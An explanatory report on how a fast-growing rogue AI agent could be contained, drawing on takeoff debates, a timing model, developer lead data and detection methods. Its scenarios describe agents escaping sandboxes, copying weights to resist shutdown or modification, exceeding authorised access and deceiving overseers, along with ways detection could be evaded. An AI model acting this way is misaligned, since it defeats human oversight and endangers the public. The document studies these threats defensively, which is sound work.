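# Containing a fast-growing AI through early detection and coalitions of weaker agents

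## What it would mean to contain a fast-growing AI

Containing an AI system means stopping it from gaining further power and removing its means of acting. This is hardest when the system's abilities are growing quickly, because a response that would have worked last month may fail today. But for some time, even a fast-growing system will be weaker than the people, companies, governments and other AI systems that could oppose it put together. Writers on AI risk have disagreed since at least 2008 about how long this period would last and whether the rest of the world could use it to stop the system.

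AI agents are programs built around an AI model that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent can run code, send messages or operate a web browser over many steps without a person approving each one. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with the weights and suitable machines can run many copies of the model at once. "Compute" means both these machines, mostly specialised chips in data centres, and the amount of calculation they perform. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no connection to the outside, to contain mistakes and attacks.

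### A scenario

Suppose a company is testing a new agent in a sandbox. The agent is better at programming and hacking than any other system of its day, and training has left it with an aim its developers did not intend. It finds a way out to the internet and begins to copy itself onto machines the company does not own. A working copy needs more than the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, also lists the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the code needs to run. The copies earn and steal money, rent more compute with it, and use some of it to improve their own code. After a month they occupy one ten-thousandth of the world's AI chips. No single company's security staff can match them at hacking, but other people still control the rest of the chips, along with the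 power stations, banks and armies.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "power-seeking agent" in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outside observers might detect such systems. This agent escapes the environment it started in and acquires resources on its own. In June 2026, the researchers judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the necessary capabilities, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. A real incident resembles part of this scenario. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into some of its production infrastructure (*Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, 2026).

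On the first day, one engineer could have stopped the agent by switching off a machine. If its copies came to control most of the world's chips and could defend them, probably nobody could stop it. At a month old, it might beat any one opponent but would very likely lose to all of them at once.

### What counts as containment

In computer security, "containment" often means keeping a program inside its sandbox, but the term can also cover an agent that has already left. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment from a later step, threat neutralization. A contained system may survive, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Neutralization then eliminates the threat, and it has to happen before anyone relaxes the emergency measures, or the danger will resume. Gruetzemacher would contain an AI by cutting off what it depends on, which at global scale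 means data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power. The agent in the scenario has no robots or factories yet, so its vulnerable points are data centres and networks.

Gruetzemacher uses the definition of loss of control from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Containment applies to the cases where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Gruetzemacher treats the impossible cases as those where the AI has reached what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

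That threshold depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An agent could therefore be able to kill a great many people and still be containable. Great ability is not sufficient either, and the copies in the scenario are dangerous because they act together. Katja Grace (2014) observes in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that copies of one AI could outperform the rest of humanity while working for many different owners, in which case no single party would have the advantage.

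Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one years. The agent in the scenario needs a little over thirteen doublings to go from one ten-thousandth of the world's chips to as many as everyone else combined. That takes about three months at one doubling a week, or about thirteen years at one a year. Compute is only a rough stand-in for power, and better software could shorten either time.

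A coalition is a set of people, states, companies or AI systems that act together against an agent stronger than any one of them. It does not need a treaty. For example, a dozen cloud providers would form a coalition if they agreed by telephone to cut off the same customer.

### Where the dispute comes from

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012) included the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. The best-known account of how this might happen comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the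 First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not write mainly to warn against it.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introductory *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation there. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes more of the passage, including Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

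Good's passage follows one machine and its successors. It leaves open whether other machines, slightly behind, would be improving at the same time. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated this question in blog posts in late 2008, which later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

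They also disagreed about how much growth the idea required. Hanson measured capability by something like economic output and estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to conquering the world, which on Yudkowsky's account would take about a week. Yudkowsky thought that was too much growth to assign to the week. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the whole rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

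Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, supplied the vocabulary now used to discuss the problem. In chapter 5, as Grace summarises it, he asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. That depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, which a faster takeoff widens and the spread of ideas can narrow. Leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom also considered that governments anticipating an intelligence explosion might monitor or seize projects, though a small project that had been secret from the outset would be hard to trace. Governments might also fail to notice, for instance if firms and academics resisted any suggestion that their research was dangerous.

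### Runaway or balance

On the runaway view, a single system outgrows everyone else before they react. Yudkowsky's historical model was the first molecule that could copy itself. No other process on the early Earth was searching for better designs, so the molecule's descendants faced no competition and filled the planet. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself would be a break of comparable size. He also thought intelligence could go far beyond the human level, since human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and human thinking has many obvious flaws. Bostrom added that if growth is accelerating, a project that starts its takeoff just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader finishes. If capability doubles every week, for example, a project four weeks behind has one sixteenth of the leader's capability.

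On the balance view, many rivals of similar strength keep any one of them in check. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its own tools to improve its tools and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and never became radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback in Engelbart's case was too weak, because better tools did not give his team better brains. Engelbart's case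 alone cannot settle how strong the feedback would be in an AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, put rough numbers on the balance view in a guest note to Grace's guide. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the whole world unless the edge is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. It would then be equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar enterprise, at a time when the world produced around eighty trillion dollars a year. A team that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise. One reader objected that an AI that controlled the world's armies would not need half the world's economy, and that an AI might steal what others made. Christiano thought it more likely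 that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm could steal on that scale unpunished.

AI systems could take part in the balance. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, said in a 2007 talk at Stanford that people would probably think too slowly to monitor advanced AIs, "but AIs could monitor AIs", under a shared constitution that each had an interest in enforcing. The defenders would then include systems only slightly less capable than the strongest one. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed the balance view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that a modest lead could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff.

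Christiano agreed with the other side that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He doubted that such a jump was likely. Even if he is right, the balance view also assumes that rivals of similar strength would be willing to act against the front-runner, and some of them might prefer to trade with it.

### The chain that containment requires

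Hanson's remark about having a year to destroy a visible AI leaves out several steps. Someone has to notice the danger. Enough parties then have to agree to act and keep cooperating while they do, and their methods have to work in time. Containment fails if any of these steps fails.

In the scenario, the first people to notice the AI might be staff at a cloud provider, to whom it would look like a customer that buys a lot of compute and pays its bills. The sighting is useful only once someone works out that the customer is an AI. Getting enough parties to agree to contain it is even harder, because the developer may fear liability, the providers would lose revenue, and one government may suspect another of using the emergency to shut down its AI industry. How many parties are enough depends on what the agent already controls. If most of its copies run at three companies, those three may be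 enough.

A coalition can also break up. Readers of Grace's guide argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large American empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. One pointed out that many local rebels had joined the invaders, expecting to benefit from the new order, and another mentioned the diseases the Spaniards brought. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies in the same way, perhaps by advising one side in a war. The comparison is loose, but it shows how a much larger side can lose when part of it defects.

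Timing affects every step of containment. The response time runs from the first visible sign of danger to an action that stops it, and includes detecting, deciding and acting. If the agent doubles in size every week and governments argue for three weeks, the coalition will face an opponent eight times as large, and measures that would have been enough at the start may no longer be enough.

Containment can be unreliable even if each of the four links is fairly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The probability that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so containment fails roughly one time in three.

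Some preparation can reduce the number of decisions people must make during an emergency. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that work like trading halts in a falling stock market and need no one's agreement when they trip. They are meant mainly for accidents, such as many automated systems driving one another into a spiral, where breaking the connection ends the problem. Against an agent that adapts to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher expects to need deliberate, authorised escalation with continuing verification. People would still have to recognise the danger and agree on each further step while the agent was working against them.

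## How much time a response has

A response has to be complete before the agent becomes stronger than everyone who could stop it. The time available depends on how large the agent is when someone notices it and how fast it is gaining on its opponents. A simple model illustrates how these two factors combine, using example growth rates rather than measured ones.

### A timing model

Suppose the agent has strength A and its opponents together have strength C, where "strength" stands for whatever would decide a fight between them. The agent grows at a continuous rate a and the opponents at a rate c, so after a time t they have Ae^(at) and Ce^(ct). If a is greater than c, the agent overtakes its opponents after

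T = ln(C/A) / (a − c).

An agent that starts with 1% of its opponents' strength and doubles relative to them every month would catch up in about 6.6 months. Here C/A is 100 and a − c is ln 2, or about 0.69 a month, so the time is ln 100 / ln 2. The opponents must detect the agent, decide how to respond and act within that time.

If nobody notices the agent until it has 25% of its opponents' strength, they have two months before it matches them, enough time for two doublings. Noticing it at 12.5% would give them three months, and at 6.25% four. Each halving of the detection threshold adds only one month, because the agent doubles in that time. Detecting it at 0.1% would give defenders ten months, eight more than at 25%, but their detection would have to be 250 times as sensitive.

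Slowing the agent's growth gains more time than detecting it earlier. If its opponents cut off some of its rented compute, so that it doubles relative to them every two months instead of every one, they have twice as long to respond, whatever its size. At 1%, they would have about 13 months. To get that much time from earlier detection alone, they would have to notice the agent at a hundredth of that size.

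Delay is dangerous for the same reason. After three months, an agent noticed at 10% of its opponents' strength would be at 80%, and one noticed at 25% would be twice as strong as they are. The coalition may also have to act before the agent reaches equal strength. If it needs four times the agent's strength to be sure of winning, it has two fewer doublings in which to act, and the 6.6 months become 4.6. The same happens if only a quarter of the opponents, by strength, join in.

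Nobody has measured how fast a rogue agent would grow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks one possible yardstick, the length of the software tasks that models can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that this length doubles about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. Rivals share in that growth, so it raises c as well as a. If both rates rose tenfold, T would fall to a tenth of its value, but human decisions, such as those that need a meeting of ministers, would take as long as before.

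### What the model leaves out

No single number measures an agent's strength. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards, so a measure of the first stage alone would have missed that difference. Similarly, an agent might be better at hacking than all its opponents together and still be unable to protect a data centre from someone with a key to the building.

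Growth can also stall. An agent that runs on stolen or rented machines may run out of easy targets. If defenders remove its copies faster than it adds new ones, a falls below c and the agent never overtakes anyone. Rogue agents that cooperate may have a critical population size below which their numbers shrink. Growth can also jump. If an agent stole the weights of a better model and became eight times as strong overnight, the defenders in the example would lose three months.

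### Whether one project can pull away

The model requires a to be greater than c. This is plausible when one machine is improving and the people around it are not, but less plausible when its opponents have AI systems that are also improving.

Kokotajlo considered this harder case in 2019. He assumed Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, with growth spread over many projects. He still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

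Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If history ran ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian, and his naval examples are weaker evidence than he needed, because a fleet cannot occupy a continent even if it can sink every older ship.

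People often objected that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project either publishes its discoveries for everyone to use or hoards them for its own use. If there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 private ones, and nine rivals have 50 each, the rivals hold 450 private ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,100. The leader also makes new discoveries slightly faster, so its hoard grows faster than any single rival's without it having to outpace all of them together.

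This depends on the leader being able to keep secrets. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up a hundredfold along with research, since people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He also pointed out that AI companies can go years without a profit, so they would not have to sell their discoveries early.

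He also considered whether rivals might form a coalition, pooling their research and shutting the leader out. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends so much on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also wrote that a successful coalition would just be another project, so one project would still have the advantage. That outcome would still be a success for someone trying to contain the original leader.

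Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the original argument had "made a big mistake". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a rival discovers 100 ideas a year, a leader with 100 more ideas than the rival is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rival can find 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader must be 1,000 ideas ahead to keep its one-year lead.

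Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. This represents the case where no project shares anything. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that a project producing only a small share of overall progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through a slow takeoff, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

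He still thought that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, and that leads of this size are fairly common. But he gave up the claim that a leader could easily keep such a lead while everyone sped up. He thought that having about 30% of the important research in one company at the start of the takeoff would probably be enough to overcome this problem. A company might also gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

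One reader asked whether the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The question is unsettled, but if the reader is right, the correction matters less, because the lead in ideas can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks.

In the basic model proposed by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, one AI system starts developing before another and attacks as soon as it can. It wins if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Suppose the second system starts three weeks later and needs four weeks to prepare. A ten-week attack fails, but a five-week attack succeeds, even though the defence takes only four weeks to prepare. The time each system needs to become capable of attacking or defending doesn't affect the outcome,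 because the model assumes it is the same for both.

As an example, they suppose that someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take only days. With the probabilities they assign to that case, a single system wins at least 92% of the time, almost entirely because of the long lag. The model leaves out bargaining and the possibility that people detect and disable the first system. Christiano doubts that the lag would matter so much. According to a note called *Soft-hard takeoff*, which reconstructs his view, the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back fairly well and would soon catch up.

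### How far apart developers are

The gaps between today's developers give a rough idea of the lag. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals roughly 26 days of progress. The table uses that rate to convert the gaps between seven developers' best models into months, counting models released by the end of July 2026.

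| Developer | Best released model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

The leading scores were uncertain by about three points either way, so Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level. Moonshot, the closest Chinese developer, was a few months behind.

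Leads at the top have often been short. Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 16 days later. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3 Pro that November and lost it after 23 days. In November 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter, five points above the previous record. At a pace of 14 points a year, that is a lead of about four months. Eight days after the model's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

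Models that tie on the index can still differ in practice. In the same article, Epoch AI's staff graded the two models by hand on tasks from their own work, and the OpenAI model averaged 17 points less than Anthropic's. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. In November, Axios reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026).

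Public data reveal little about the gap between unreleased and public models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, examined METR's published scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Two of the models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models from the same dates, a lead of about three weeks at Anthropic's recent rate of progress. But dprkay took these to be versions of the public models, so their scores may be weak evidence about the next generation. An agent that escaped from an AI company might well be running on an unreleased model, while most outside defenders would have only public ones. The best-matched defenders would be other companies' internal models, which outsiders cannot compare.

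Kokotajlo's range for a decisive lead starts at about four months. On the public figures for July, Anthropic and OpenAI were much closer together than that, while everyone else was at least that far behind. The balance among released models therefore depended heavily on these two companies staying close together. If one of them stopped or fell behind, the next-best defender would be months behind the leader. A lead of that size would not necessarily have let either company take over the world, because Kokotajlo's four-month figure applies to progress a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

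### Whether progress is speeding up

If AI is already speeding up AI research, there could be less time to respond. It also matters whether the speed-up reaches every developer or only one.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, which ran between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But the speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that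 METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have received the same boost later. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other companies, and would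 make the episode a case of a rival catching up.

Other evidence supports the idea that reasoning models caused much of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. The report dates from April, so it does not cover what happened later in the year.

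In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

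OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

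In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the change is a one-time jump, and progress may slow again. In the timing model, a jump removes a fixed number of doublings from the time defenders have, while a lasting rise in the growth rate keeps shortening that time.

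Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but two broader measures of capability did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

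Disagreement about how fast AI is progressing can use up time. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published that view on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The review wasn't produced in an emergency, but an agent that doubled every month would have grown about thirteenfold in that time.

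Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, also shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast would be considerably weaker if that company had mostly been catching up.

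## Noticing a dangerous agent early

Defenders can use only the time left after someone notices the agent. The signs would be scattered among its developer, the companies whose machines and networks it uses, members of the public who come across its work, and governments. None of them sees everything, and those with the most detailed records often have reasons not to share them.

### Who can see what

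An AI's developer sees more of its behavior than anyone else. Before releasing a model, the developer can test whether it can break into computer systems or copy itself. Once agents are working inside the company, logs record their instructions and commands, and often the reasoning they wrote before acting. An automated monitor can read these logs and raise alerts. OpenAI ran such a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of runs, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues an aim of its own. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but this is a fairly weak test because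 employees report only what they notice. Someone also has to act on the alerts, and people missed some of them in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

Once an agent runs on someone else's machines, its developer can no longer see most of what it does. Cloud providers can see how much compute an account uses and who pays for it, and network operators can see which machines are exchanging data. They might notice a sudden rise in chip use, or someone using a stolen password from an unfamiliar place. But a single agent would be a small customer, since Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one might produce five million tokens (word fragments) a day, at a cost of about $75. A thousand such agents would cost $75,000 a day, which could look like the bill of a growing software company. Some model providers also let business customers turn off logging of what their agents read and write.

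Outsiders can look for dangerous agents through open-source intelligence, the systematic use of public information such as code repositories, internet address records and satellite images of data centres. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that collects conversations with AI systems that users post online. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it found 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour in more than 183,000 transcripts, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. In July 2026 it recorded more than 300, nearly double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Some of the rise may come from more people using agents and posting about them. The transcripts show how models treat their users, so they probably wouldn't reveal a copy of a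 model running unnoticed on a rented server.

Governments can obtain information that others will not volunteer by requiring companies to report incidents, sending inspectors and protecting whistleblowers. They also watch one another's projects. But reporting requirements tend to fall on the largest developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to a new regulation in New York State by calling for independent reporting that also covers open models, which anyone can download and run. They point out that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread, and no developer or model provider would have had logs of its reasoning.

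Reports can also come late. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang recount. Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to the timeline in Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Google may have known and acted well before then, but anyone who depended on the announcement learned of the break-ins about four months after they happened.

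### What outsiders could detect now

Bollinger and colleagues based their June 2026 study on published work and 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigation and AI safety. They describe two kinds of threat. The first is the power-seeking agent, which escapes and gathers resources. In their example, an agent inside an AI company's research systems works out that the next evaluations may lead the company to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks it obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate and copies its weights to outside machines. Staff eventually notice the odd resource use and try to isolate the agent, but by then several copies are running elsewhere.

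The second threat is institutional compromise, in which an organisation gives an agent wide access to its systems and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. In the example, a defence ministry's logistics system starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and gives explanations that satisfy its overseers. After six months the armed forces can hardly override it without disrupting their operations, and they discover the damage in wartime, when forward positions run short. The researchers think today's AI systems already have the abilities this requires, so they would give it priority in the near term. Such an agent would be hard to contain even though everyone knew where it was, because the ministry would depend on it.

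An escaped agent has to get its resources from somewhere, so it should leave traces in network traffic, bills and server records. The logistics system leaves almost none of these, because the ministry has authorised everything it does. Outsiders might instead see purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers, or budgets drifting away from stated policy. The study rates twelve traces, seven of which are listed below, by how feasible they are to detect and how much they would reveal.

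| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative behaviour | High | High |
| Far more work or skill than the task calls for | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on new machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
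| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Activity at an inhuman pace or without breaks | Medium | Low |

Copies on new machines would be the clearest sign of an agent that needs containing, but outsiders would struggle to see them. Some of the better-rated signs have little evidence behind them. Three of the specialists agreed that an agent's output is the most reliable sign, because a human intruder does the minimum while an AI may do far more than it needs to. For instance, a person falsifying accounts would change a few numbers, while an AI might rewrite the database's whole history. But none of the three had seen a rogue AI attack. Timing was rated poorly because it is easy to fake. Investigators once spotted an agent that had worked on a public code site for 56 hours without a break, but a later agent could work only during office hours.

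The specialists disagreed most about whether monitoring network traffic would reveal a dangerous agent. Running an advanced model takes at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and some designs need more than seventy, so a small number of cloud companies run most of these models. An agent that uses such a model from an ordinary laptop has to send every step of its reasoning to one of these companies. A cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". A software engineer thought trying to tell agents' activity from people's was futile. A third specialist, who had spent years on systems meant to flag unusual behaviour automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". Ordinary programmers now generate so much of the same traffic that only unusual volumes or timing stand out. Monitoring would also miss an agent that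 ran stolen weights on rented chips, because it would send no such traffic. The company renting out the chips would have the best chance of noticing that agent.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources can supplement other detection methods but cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most informative records are private, and one specialist thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share them voluntarily. An investigation from public sources takes hours to weeks, while an agent might acquire resources within hours. The researchers therefore want AI systems to sort through the data and people to judge the results.

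### Intervening before AI research is automated

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early case for looking for warning signs earlier in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. In their main scenario, one generation of AI systems makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and preliminary estimates for the next generation suggest a tenfold speed-up. The company refuses to slow down because it fears its competitors. Its researchers gradually stop understanding the experiments, and within days to months the system is far more intelligent than the best human scientists.

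They argue that the best time to intervene is before this acceleration begins. By the end of the scenario, earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security measures meant to control it. The government would therefore need to detect when AI starts to automate research, which comes well before any attempt to take over. They recommend regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, who are often the first to notice a new ability. Government institutes would test the models. Companies would file reports, and whistleblowers would have a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear power stations. Within 48 hours of a warning, the government would halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts.

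Much of the scenario's background has since come closer to reality. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is at the bottom of the range the scenario gives for the generation before the crisis. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, the best time to intervene is now or has already passed. Agents have also broken out of test environments and reached real systems. In 2024, this was still only a worry for the scenario's safety team.

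Detection has advanced less. The study relied partly on a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. METR's investigation at Anthropic resembled the proposed interviews and inspections, but METR is not a government body, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with AI capabilities.

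### False alarms

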